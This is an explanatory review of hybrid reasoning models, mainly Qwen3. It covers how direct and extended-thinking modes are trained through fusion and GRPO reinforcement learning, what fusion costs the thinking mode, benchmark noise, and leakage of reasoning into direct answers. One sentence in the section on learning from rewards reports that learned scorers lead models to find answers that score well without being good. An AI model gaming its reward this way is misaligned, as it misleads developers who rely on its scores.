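# Teaching reasoning models to switch between direct answers and extended thinking, and what the training does to their reasoning

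## Direct answers, extended thinking and how one model offers both

A hybrid reasoning model is a language model that can either answer a question directly or first write out a long chain of reasoning, with false starts and checks. Extended thinking takes more computing time and usually gives better results on hard mathematics, science and programming, but direct answers are enough for many everyday requests. Developers build both modes into one model so that they don't have to run two, and users or software can choose the mode for each question. Much of the research on these models uses Qwen3, a family of openly released hybrid models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

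### What a chain of reasoning adds

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure draws one, and the model takes the text so far, new token included, as the input for the next step. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which Xu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners*, write as

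$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the question, y the response, y<sub>t</sub> its t-th token, y<sub>&lt;t</sub> the tokens before that one, and θ the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Because the draw is random, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. And because each token depends on all the earlier ones, an intermediate result that the model has written down is available to every later step. A model that goes straight to the answer has no such notes to work from.

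Researchers first got language models to write out their reasoning by asking for it, with prompts as simple as "Let's think step by step". *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts how more recent systems are trained to reason at length instead of relying on the prompt. A language model trained this way is called a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually pure example, R1-Zero, which the company DeepSeek trained from a general pretrained model. R1-Zero saw no worked examples of reasoning at this stage and was rewarded only for a correct final answer and the right layout. During training, its average score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer without any reward for length, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

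Writing one long chain differs from making many short attempts. DeepSeek also sampled 64 answers to each AIME 2024 problem from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, and kept the most common one. This raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while the finished DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on single attempts. DeepSeek attributes the gap to the fact that separate attempts cannot build on one another, whereas a reasoning model can go back and correct a mistake within the same chain. The two models differ in many ways besides answer length, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the chain.

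### One set of weights, two prompts

Before a chat model receives a message, software wraps it in a template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Reasoning models also use a pair of think tags to mark the start and end of their reasoning, and the text between the tags is called the think block. R1-Zero's template included an instruction to reason between such tags, and part of the model's reward depended on their presence.

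In a hybrid model, the template also selects the mode. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Qwen3. In thinking mode, the prompt ends where the assistant's turn begins, and the model writes the opening tag, its reasoning, the closing tag and the answer. In direct mode, the template adds four tokens to the prompt: an opening tag, a blank line, a closing tag and another blank line. The thinking stage is then already over, so whatever the model writes next counts as the answer.

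Developers can select direct mode with a software setting, and users can also type a short flag into a message. According to the Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the model should follow the last flag in the conversation. If there is no flag, it uses extended thinking.

A hybrid model uses the same weights for direct answers and extended thinking, and the only difference between the modes is four tokens in the prompt. Researchers often call the modes "fast" and "slow" thinking, and Xu and colleagues call Qwen3-4B a "fast-slow fusion model". The terms come from psychology, where they distinguish quick intuition from deliberate effort. They are only an analogy for a hybrid model, because it has no separate, faster network.

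Those four tokens have a large effect. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, ran Qwen3-8B, a version with about eight billion weights, in both modes on two mathematics tests and one science test:

| Test | Thinking: accuracy | Thinking: average tokens | Direct: accuracy | Direct: average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.8% | 4,384 | 82.9% | 958 |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 11,395 | 24.0% | 4,062 |
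| GPQA | 59.1% | 7,451 | 47.9% | 1,365 |

On the easier MATH500 problems, thinking uses more than four times as many tokens and raises accuracy by ten points. On AIME, it nearly triples the number of tokens and more than doubles the score. The table also shows that a "direct" answer need not be short. Direct mode removes the thinking stage, but the standard prompt for mathematics still includes an instruction to reason step by step, so the visible answer normally contains some working.

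An empty think block shortens the output even of models that never had a direct mode. Xu and colleagues tried it on a small DeepSeek model trained only on long reasoning and on the hybrid Qwen3-4B, and it cut the output of both by more than 70% on AIME 2025. Part of the switch therefore seems to need no separate training, because a model that has learned to put its reasoning between think tags tends to write less of it after the closing tag.

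### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

Developers shape these behaviours in two main ways. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with the responses they want and adjust the model's weights to make each token of those responses more probable. To teach both modes, they mix examples that have full think blocks with examples that have empty ones.

Distillation fine-tunes a model, the student, on responses from a stronger model, the teacher. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with its large model and fine-tuned smaller models from other developers on them. A student with 32 billion weights reached 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. In another variant of distillation, the student writes the response, and training moves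 its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The Qwen team used both variants for its smaller Qwen3 models, with teacher outputs in both direct-answer and extended-thinking modes.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own practice answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely, so the model needs no example responses to copy. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scorer is a program with a fixed rule. It compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs submitted code against test cases. DeepSeek preferred such rules for reasoning tasks because, in its experience, training with a learned scorer encourages the model to find answers that score well without being good. However, a rule that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a careful derivation if both end in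 the same number.

The usual way to turn these rewards into changes in the weights is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect, and judges each answer against the prediction. GRPO drops the second model. It samples a group of G answers to the same question and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. If answer i earns reward r<sub>i</sub>, its advantage is

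$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their average.

Zhu and colleagues use a setting with five answers to a question, where a correct answer gets a reward of +1 and a wrong one gets −1. Suppose one of the five is correct.

- The mean reward is (1 − 4) / 5 = −0.6.
- The correct answer lies 1.6 above the mean, and each wrong answer lies 0.4 below it.
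- The squared distances add up to 2.56 + 4 × 0.16 = 3.2. Dividing by 4 (the group size minus one) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.894.
- The correct answer's advantage is 1.6 / 0.894 = +1.79. Each wrong answer's is −0.4 / 0.894 = −0.45.

Software that divides by 5 instead of 4 would give +2 and −0.5. Using rewards of 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1 would not change the results, because the formula rescales them.

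Every token in an answer then receives that answer's advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. A limit keeps each update small. Once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion from its value when the model wrote the answer (20% in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues), moving it further in the same direction doesn't improve the training objective. Many versions add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

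If four of the five answers in a group are correct, each correct one gets +0.45 and the wrong one gets −1.79. If only one is correct, it gets +1.79, so a rare success on a hard question counts for much more than a routine success on an easy one. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. A pointless detour in a correct answer gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. GRPO by itself doesn't favor longer or shorter answers, or one mode over the other. Any such pressure has to come from the rewards or from whichever kind of answer happens to be correct more often.

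### The tests and how far to trust them

Several tests recur in this research. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a high-school contest with numerical answers that a program can easily check. MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest tasks, and evaluators usually state the dates their tasks come from.

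GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. These are the hardest questions in a set of 448. On the full set, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field scored 65%, and skilled non-experts scored 34% after more than half an hour each with unrestricted web access.

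AIME gets the most attention of these benchmarks and is by far the smallest. One year's contest has 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random sampling seed. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by as much as 15 points. Many of the improvements that other papers had reported for small reasoning models were small enough to be due to chance.

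The usual remedy is to sample k answers to each problem and report the average share that are correct, called pass@1 or avg@k. Hochlehnert and colleagues treat ten runs as the minimum. DeepSeek and the Qwen team both use 64 samples for AIME. Smaller groups often use eight or fewer, which leaves a lot of noise. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B's eight-sample average on AIME 2024 was 42.9%, 43.8% or 47.5%, depending on the seed. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 2.0 points across 16 repetitions of an eight-sample test of another model. With this much noise, a gap of two or three points between two models on one AIME year is weak evidence that either is better. Scores on MATH500, which has nearly 17 times as many problems, are much steadier.

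Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, and taking more samples per problem cannot make them represent mathematics in general. With 64 samples per problem, the largest Qwen3 model scored 85.7% on AIME 2024 and 81.5% on AIME 2025. Hariri and colleagues argue that a score reflects the whole set-up, including the prompt, sampling settings and token limit, and not just the weights. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies. Token limits still matter when a study compares the two modes, because a long chain that runs out of room before it reaches an answer usually counts as wrong.

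### Three questions about a hybrid model

Whether training has produced a good hybrid model is really three questions, and success on one does not guarantee success on the others.

Mode control is how reliably a model follows the setting for direct answers or extended thinking. Users select direct mode for a prompt answer and thinking mode for the full benefit of the reasoning. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the model followed the setting, because a model that ignores direct mode and reasons at length in its visible answer may well score higher. Studies therefore also measure output length and count phrases typical of long reasoning.

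When nobody sets the switch, a model chooses well if it reasons at length on the questions where doing so changes the result and answers the rest directly. The natural comparisons are the same model always thinking and the same model never thinking. Accuracy alone can't show whether the model chooses well, because a model that thinks about every question can be highly accurate while saving no computation.

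Developers have a practical reason to run reinforcement learning with every practice answer in direct mode, here called thinking-off training, because shorter answers make the training cheaper. But both modes share their weights, so each update made for direct mode also alters thinking mode. The model's long reasoning might decay from disuse, stay as it was or even improve, and finding out requires a test with thinking switched back on. A better score in direct mode is not enough because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, it could mean that the model has learned new ways to solve problems, or that reasoning it already had in thinking mode has begun to appear in its direct answers.

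## Fusing the two modes by fine-tuning, and the cost to the thinking mode

Adding a direct mode to a model can weaken its thinking mode, because the same weights produce both. Developers usually build a hybrid model through thinking mode fusion, in which they take a model that already reasons at length and fine-tune it on a mixture of thinking and direct examples. The direct examples make the model more inclined to answer without extended reasoning. They contain empty think blocks, which let the model learn to separate the two behaviours, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will. In experiments so far, the thinking mode usually gets only slightly worse, mostly on hard problems, and the direct examples may not be the cause.

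### How Qwen3 acquired its two modes

After general pretraining, the Qwen team put its two flagship models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, through four stages of post-training. The first two stages taught the models to reason at length, and the third added the direct mode.

The first stage was a short round of fine-tuning on long reasoning. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the team collected problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science that had known answers or test cases. It dropped problems that an older model could solve without writing out its reasoning. QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from the same team, then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. The team discarded solutions with wrong answers, heavy repetition, obvious guesswork or a summary that contradicted the thinking. It used few examples and training steps because it wanted to teach the models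 the pattern of long reasoning and leave the main improvement to the next stage.

That second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO on only 3,995 problems, which the team chose to be as hard as possible while still within the model's ability. Over 170 training steps, the larger model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.

In the third stage, fusion, the team built the thinking half of the training mixture by having the second-stage model solve the first-stage problems and keeping the solutions that passed the team's checks. The model was therefore training on its own reasoning, which should disturb that reasoning less than training on reasoning from another source. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the purpose was to stop the extra fine-tuning from undoing the gains of the second stage. The direct half was much broader, covering programming, mathematics, creative writing,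 role-play, question answering and work in many languages, with extra translation tasks for languages that have little training text. The report does not give the size of either half.

Each training example also indicates its mode. A thinking example normally has the flag /think in the user's message or in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. A direct example has the flag /no_think, and its response starts with an empty think block. The software setting supplies this block, but if a user only types the flag, the model has to produce the block itself. The team left /think out of some thinking examples to make thinking the default, and scattered several flags at random through longer conversations to teach the model to follow the latest one.

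Fusion trains the model to answer after both full and empty think blocks. As a side effect, the model can also answer after a half-finished one, which the Qwen team did not train it to do. Users can therefore set a limit on the thinking. When the model reaches the limit, software inserts a one-sentence note that time is short and closes the think block, and the model answers from the reasoning it has so far.

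The last stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Some rewards came from fixed rules, some from a model that compared the response with a reference answer, and some from a learned model of human preferences. Obeying the flags also earned reward. On ThinkFollow, an in-house test of long conversations with randomly placed flags, Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 after fusion, which taught switching through examples alone, and 98.9 after reinforcement learning.

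Only the two flagship models went through fusion. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the smaller models, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and the mid-sized Qwen3-30B-A3B learned both modes by distillation from the flagships. In the Qwen team's test on the 8B model, distillation took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and scored higher on AIME 2024, 74.4% against 67.6%. Experiments on Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B therefore start from models that learned to switch by copying larger ones.

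The South Korean company SK Telecom arranged the stages differently for its model A.X K1. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), developers fine-tuned one copy of the pretrained model on general instructions and another on long reasoning, merged the two, and then fine-tuned the result on prompts that each came with both a thinking and a direct response. For its successor, A.X K2, they trained a single model on such pairs from the start. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that thinking examples are so much longer that they can dominate the joint training and make the model think even when told not to. A.X K2's training mixture had about 13 thinking tokens for every direct one.

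Standard fine-tuning weights every token equally, so this imbalance means that even a mixture with equal numbers of thinking and direct examples mostly trains the thinking mode. The direct mode is therefore likely to suffer more from the mixing, and the two A.X reports do treat confusion in the direct mode as the main danger.

### What Qwen3-32B lost along the way

The Qwen team tested Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages. These are some of its scores in thinking mode, as the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives them:

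| Test | After reasoning RL | After fusion | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
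| CounterFactQA (spotting false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

Fusion lowered the AIME score by 1.9 points and the LiveCodeBench score by 1.2, and general RL lowered them by another 0.5 and 1.5. Scores on science and general knowledge hardly changed. The model became much better at following instructions and using tools, even in thinking mode.

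The AIME drop is small enough that chance needs checking. With 64 answers to each of 30 problems, each score rests on n = 1,920 answers. If p is the share of correct answers, the standard error from random sampling is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is about 0.9 points for a score of 82%. The true error is smaller, because the model solves some problems nearly every time and others hardly ever, and their results barely vary between samples. For the difference between two such scores the limit is about 1.2 points. The loss from fusion is then at least one and a half standard errors, and the loss over both stages is at least two. The programming score fell as well, so the decline is probably real.

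The Qwen team conjectures that training on a wider range of general tasks weakened the model's specialised ability on hard problems, a loss the team accepted in exchange for versatility. If this is right, a model that only ever thinks would have lost about as much from the same broader training. The timing offers some support, because more than half of the decline in programming came from general RL, which did not introduce the direct mode. However, most of the decline on AIME came with fusion, which introduced the direct mode and the broader tasks together. The thinking examples covered only mathematics, programming, logic and science, and all the creative writing, role-play and translation was in direct examples, so the scores cannot separate the effect of the broader tasks from that of the direct mode.

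A third possibility is that any further fine-tuning would have weakened the thinking mode. Reinforcement learning had just trained the model on problems chosen for their difficulty, and fusion then trained it again on the problems from the first stage. Fine-tuning on only the thinking examples in the mixture would have tested this, but the team reports no such run.

### Thinking-only, direct-only and hybrid models from one base

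Wang and colleagues made the comparison missing from Qwen3's development. They fine-tuned three versions of one pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 80,000 examples each. One version was trained only on thinking examples, another only on direct examples, and the hybrid on about five thinking examples for every four direct ones. The questions came from a public collection of mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 generated the thinking responses, and the direct ones were ordinary worked solutions.

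In thinking mode, the thinking-only model scored 86.66% on MATH500 and the hybrid 86.12%. On AIME 2024 the scores were 33.33% and 29.33%. Wang and colleagues conclude that fusion leaves the ability to think unaffected. (The direct-only model served as the yardstick for the other mode, in which the hybrid gave more accurate but much longer answers, a sign of leakage.)

The conclusion is reasonable for MATH500, where the gap is fewer than three problems out of 500, but the AIME result is too noisy to support it. Nearly all the AIME scores in the paper are multiples of 1/300, which suggests ten samples for each of the 30 problems. If so, the thinking-only model got 100 of 300 answers right and the hybrid got 88. By the same formula as before, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 3.8 points, so the four-point gap is compatible with anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain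 of 3. The gap may well be due to chance, but a test this small could also miss a serious loss.

A second problem with the design is that all three models trained on the same total number of examples, so the hybrid saw only about 44,000 thinking examples, compared with 80,000 for the thinking-only model. If the hybrid does think slightly worse, it may be because it trained on fewer thinking examples. The comparison also doesn't show developers who already have a set of thinking examples what would happen if they added direct ones.

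Other experiments in the same paper come close to answering it. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of several sizes and proportions. They present size and proportion separately. The table below combines the runs and sorts them by the number of thinking examples, calculated from the paper's totals and approximate ratios. All scores are for thinking mode.

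| Thinking examples | Direct examples | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, AIME 2024 | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 9,000 | 83.2 | 18.3 | 69.1 | 8.3 |
| 16,000 | 64,000 | 83.1 | 20.6 | 69.6 | 5.3 |
| 22,000 | 18,000 | 85.5 | 19.3 | 73.4 | 10.0 |
| 27,000 | 53,000 | 84.7 | 25.0 | 74.3 | 13.3 |
| 44,000 | 36,000 | 85.9 | 27.7 | 78.1 | 20.3 |
| 53,000 | 27,000 | 86.6 | 31.3 | 78.0 | 19.3 |
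| 78,000 | 62,000 | 86.6 | 36.0 | 82.0 | 23.7 |

Scores rise with the number of thinking examples, and the number of direct examples makes little visible difference. With the total fixed at 80,000 examples, raising the direct share from a third to four fifths cut the thinking examples from 53,000 to 16,000, and Qwen's AIME score fell from 31.3% to 20.6%. The loss of thinking examples accounts for this drop, since the other mixtures with so few of them score about as low.

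The thinking mode may still lose a little accuracy when direct examples greatly outnumber thinking ones. Linear interpolation between the first and third rows gives MATH500 scores of about 84.2 for Qwen and 71.0 for Llama at 16,000 thinking examples. The actual scores, with 64,000 direct examples in the mixture, are 1.0 and 1.4 points lower. Differences this small could also arise between two runs of the same training.

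The bottom row comes closest to a fair test of adding direct data. The Qwen hybrid, trained on 78,000 thinking and 62,000 direct examples, scored 86.6% on MATH500 and 36.0% on AIME. The thinking-only model, trained on 80,000 thinking examples, scored 86.7% and 33.3%, so there is no sign that the direct data hurt performance. The comparison is imperfect because the thinking-only model started from the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B and the hybrid from the chat version.

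### Llama's fall and a suspicious rise

In a later version of their paper, Wang and colleagues tested a two-phase recipe, with thinking examples alone first and then the mixture, on three families of models. The third is Phi-4, a 14-billion-weight model from Microsoft. They added MMLU-STEM, the science, mathematics and engineering part of a large multiple-choice exam. The thinking-mode scores were:

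| Model | MATH500: thinking-only | MATH500: hybrid | MMLU-STEM: thinking-only | MMLU-STEM: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.06 | 86.50 | 85.79 | 85.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.34 | 80.46 | 66.95 | 78.94 |
| Phi-4-14B | 92.00 | 92.48 | 70.57 | 93.63 |

Llama lost almost seven points on MATH500, or about 34 of the 500 problems, and its responses became a third longer. Random sampling cannot explain a drop that large. Taken at face value, the drop contradicts the claim that fusion leaves thinking unaffected.

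This comparison may not be fair, however. Wang and colleagues do not say how they obtained the thinking-only Llama and Phi models in this test. The Llama hybrids in their other experiments reached 80.7% to 82.0% with about 78,000 thinking examples, and their scores were still rising as the data grew. The thinking-only score of 87.3% is well above that trend and close to the 89.1% that the Qwen team reports for DeepSeek's distilled Llama model of the same size, which was trained on 800,000 samples. The thinking-only model may therefore have had more or better training than the hybrid. Alternatively, direct examples may lower Llama's score by several points, perhaps because it began with weaker mathematics than Qwen and had more to learn from the same data. The paper doesn't include an experiment that would show which explanation is right.

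The gains on MMLU-STEM are just as hard to trust. Adding direct solutions to mathematics problems should not teach Phi-4 enough science to raise its score from 71% to 94%. Response length does not explain the gains either, since Llama's responses grew much longer on this test and Phi's became shorter.

Answer format is a more likely cause. A program grades the exam by looking for the chosen option in an expected form, so a model that reasons correctly but presents its choice in another way gets no credit. Other scores in the paper suggest such losses. On the full MMLU exam, Wang and colleagues report 46.2% for the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B and 70.5% for that of Phi-4. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the same two models 75.4% and 85.3% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions. The choice of exam cannot account for the 29-point gap for Qwen2.5-7B, because the Qwen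 team's scores for the pretrained version of that model differ by only three points between the two exams.

If the grader missed many correct answers, part of the hybrids' advantage may come from stating their answers in a form it recognises. This argument is weaker for Llama, whose chat version scores about the same in both papers. The paper doesn't report how often the grader found no answer in a response, which would help settle the question. Without that count, the MMLU-STEM gains are poor evidence that fusion improves thinking, and they cannot offset Llama's loss on MATH500.

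### Adding direct examples to a fixed set of thinking examples

In *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) avoided the main flaw of the matched comparison by keeping the number of thinking examples at 1,500 while adding between 375 and 6,000 direct ones. They also varied the order, putting the thinking examples first, putting the direct examples first, or interleaving the two. They did three training runs for each combination of amount and order.

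Averaged over the three orders, the accuracies were:

| Direct examples added | Thinking-mode accuracy | Direct-mode accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 375 | 0.224 | 0.685 |
| 500 | 0.222 | 0.680 |
| 750 | 0.216 | 0.696 |
| 1,500 | 0.192 | 0.683 |
| 3,000 | 0.189 | 0.687 |
| 4,500 | 0.198 | 0.705 |
| 6,000 | 0.199 | 0.701 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that more direct training makes thinking less accurate. Thinking accuracy falls by 2.5 points from one end of the table to the other, or about nine problems on a test of 375, but nearly all of the drop occurs between 750 and 1,500 direct examples. Accuracy then stays level or recovers slightly while the number of direct examples quadruples.

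The order of training changed the size of the loss. With the thinking examples first, accuracy at the two ends of the range fell from 0.221 to 0.188. With the direct examples first it fell from 0.227 to 0.200, and with interleaving from 0.225 to 0.208. One would expect this if the model partly forgets what it practised early on. Qwen3's flagship models and Wang and colleagues' two-phase models also learned the thinking mode first, but their last round of fine-tuning still contained thinking examples.

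Cao and colleagues also report that accuracy in the two modes is negatively correlated, at −0.58, and take this as a sign that the modes interfere with each other. But their results table has 21 pairs of accuracies, one for each combination of order and amount, and the correlation across these pairs is only about −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few points. The −0.58 may come from a line fitted to medians, which the legend of their graph mentions. The averages above are better evidence than the correlation that fusing the modes harms the thinking mode.

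Even the averages show a loss only relative to runs with fewer direct examples. With equal numbers of thinking and direct examples, the direct examples reduced the benefit of the thinking examples, but all three orders still left the model better at thinking than before the training.

The starting model was Qwen3-4B, which already had both modes from distillation. The experiment thus concerns a light retouching of a finished hybrid. Fusion normally gives a direct mode to a model that has none. The method of training was light as well. Cao and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it:

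$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here B and A are narrow matrices that share an inner dimension r = 16, and α = 64 is a scaling constant. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, the correction has 128,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. Such a small correction leaves less room for two behaviours to develop side by side, but it also limits how much damage the training can do. The results may therefore not carry over to full fine-tuning, which could learn the two behaviours better or do more damage.

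The direct examples were grade-school word problems from GSM8K, which take a few steps of arithmetic, while the thinking examples were much harder problems from OpenMathReasoning. Only the thinking prompts included an instruction to reason step by step. Cao and colleagues then tested each mode on its own kind of problem. Adding direct examples also added easy problems and lengthened training, with four times as many steps at the top of the range as at the bottom. Thinking may have declined because the model spent most of its training on simple arithmetic. A run with thinking responses to the same easy problems would have separated these effects.

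Length limits are another weakness. Cao and colleagues cut every training example at 5,120 tokens and stopped the model at the same length when they tested its thinking. They give the average length of the thinking traces as 11,877, without a unit. The unit is probably characters, because the test responses average up to 7,081 on the same scale, which would exceed the 5,120-token limit if it were tokens. In that case most traces would fit, and only the longest would lose their endings. If the unit is tokens, most examples broke off before the closing think tag and the answer, and the model was learning to think without finishing.

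The limit matters more during the test. Wang and colleagues report that, given enough tokens, the untuned Qwen3-4B uses about 4,700 per MATH500 problem and scores 92%, and uses about 11,600 per AIME problem and scores 62%. A limit of 5,120 tokens would stop it in the middle of many hard problems, which probably explains part of the low accuracy of around 20%. The limit does not explain the trend, since the runs with the fewest direct examples wrote the longest responses and still scored best. But because the test stops long reasoning early, it is a poor measure of how well the models reason at length.

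The direct-mode scores are probably too low because the grading program failed to match some correct answers. The untuned Qwen3-4B got 68.3% on GSM8K, while the Qwen team reports 87.8% for the pretrained model, before any instruction training, with four worked examples in the prompt. Such grading errors would obscure any real relation between the scores in the two modes.

### How large the cost is

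Most of the estimated losses are small, though they come from very different settings. Qwen3-32B lost 1.9 points on AIME during fusion, the hybrid from the matched comparison scored four points lower with a wide margin of error, and Qwen3-4B's thinking accuracy fell by 2.5 points. None of these models lost its ability to reason at length, and on MATH500 the Qwen hybrids did as well as thinking-only models. The Llama result is the exception, but its baseline is in doubt.

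Whether the direct mode itself is responsible is less clear. Every measured loss has another possible cause: the breadth of Qwen3's new tasks, the smaller number of thinking examples in the matched comparison, or the easy problems added to Qwen3-4B's training. The best evidence comes from the mixtures of different sizes, where the number of thinking examples predicts the score far better than the number of direct ones. The practical lesson is to keep enough thinking examples in the fusion mixture and not to end training on direct examples alone.

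Even a small loss on the hardest problems can matter to a developer who competes on them, and Qwen later went back to separate models for the two modes. Researchers could test whether the loss is avoidable by fine-tuning three copies of one reasoning model on the same thinking examples. The second copy would also train on direct answers to additional problems, and the third on thinking responses to those same problems. If only the second copy became worse at long reasoning, the direct mode would be the cause.

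## Why the direct mode goes on reasoning

Hybrid models often go on reasoning after a user has switched thinking off. The think block stays empty, but the visible answer is long and contains backtracking and self-corrections. Researchers call this failure of mode control leakage. Better training data reduces it, and so does giving each mode some weights of its own. On hard problems, however, much of the direct mode's accuracy seems to come from the leaked reasoning, and several methods that shorten direct answers make them less accurate.

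### How to tell that a model is leaking

Wang and colleagues show a typical case. They gave Qwen3-8B a geometry problem from AIME 2024 in direct mode. The model worked through numbered steps, interrupted itself with "Wait — this is not correct", and ended with the wrong answer, 51. In thinking mode it gave the correct answer, 113.

To measure leakage over whole tests, they compared the length of Qwen3-8B's direct answers with that of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with no thinking mode. They also counted reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". The table shows averages per answer, calculated from their totals.

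| Test | Chat model: tokens | Qwen3-8B direct: tokens | Qwen3-8B direct: reflection words | Qwen3-8B thinking: reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 703 | 958 | 0.13 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 1,729 | 4,062 | 0.61 | 40.6 |
| GPQA | 775 | 1,365 | 0.31 | 33.4 |

On AIME, where Qwen3-8B scores 24% in direct mode and 63% in thinking mode, its direct answers were more than twice as long as the chat model's, which contained no reflection words at all. (The text of the paper gives 646 as Qwen3-8B's total of reflection words on AIME. According to the tables, 646 is the total for MATH500 and the AIME total is 184.)

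The word counts suggest that leakage in the released Qwen3 models is mild. On MATH500, at most 13% of the direct answers contain a reflection word. Zhu and colleagues counted a longer list of words and phrases in answers to three years of AIME problems. They found an average of 1.3 per direct answer from Qwen3-8B, compared with about 120 to 130 in the thinking mode of the Qwen3 models they tested.

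Length is weaker evidence than it looks because the chat model is a generation older than Qwen3. A newer model may write longer answers for reasons unrelated to its thinking mode.

Wang and colleagues also used another language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, to classify each answer as having no reasoning, implicit reasoning (an empty think block followed by visible reasoning or reflection) or explicit reasoning inside the think block. It classified 92% to 100% of direct answers from three sizes of Qwen3 as having implicit reasoning.

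This result probably exaggerates the problem. The model was prompted to reason step by step, so an answer that only shows its working can meet the definition of implicit reasoning. The judge labeled 98% of Qwen3-8B's AIME answers as containing reasoning in a run with only 24 reflection words, so many of those labels must have been based on something else.

A control experiment from largely the same group gives the judge some support. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Path-Lock Expert* that the judge consistently found no reasoning in the answers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But those answers average 1,729 tokens on AIME and surely contain some working too. They have no think tags, whereas Qwen3's output has an empty think block, so the judge may have relied partly on that block.

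### How one word brings the reasoning back

An empty think block suppresses long reasoning without removing the ability, and a small change to the prompt can partly undo the effect. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the empty block in Qwen3-8B's prompt and added "Okay" after it, the word that usually begins the model's thinking. Accuracy on three years of AIME rose from 21.3% to 55.3%, compared with 71.6% in thinking mode. The number of times the model used "wait" and similar words rose from 447 to 19,360, nearly half of the thinking-mode total.

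The think tags matter less than the opening word "Okay". When Yang and colleagues left out the opening tag, or replaced it with an invented "reason" tag, the model still scored 72.7% on AIME as long as the response began with "Okay". The word had a weaker effect when the full empty block was in place, so the block does suppress some of the reasoning.

The trigger seems to come from the training data. Many public collections of reasoning examples contain output from earlier reasoning models, which tends to open with "Okay" or "Alright". Yang and colleagues also examined a model whose training examples began with "We need", where later tokens attended most to "We" instead.

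The model has learned to associate certain wording with long reasoning, and these experiments suggest that leakage may start when a direct answer drifts into similar wording. However, Yang and colleagues inserted the trigger themselves and did not trace how leakage begins on its own.

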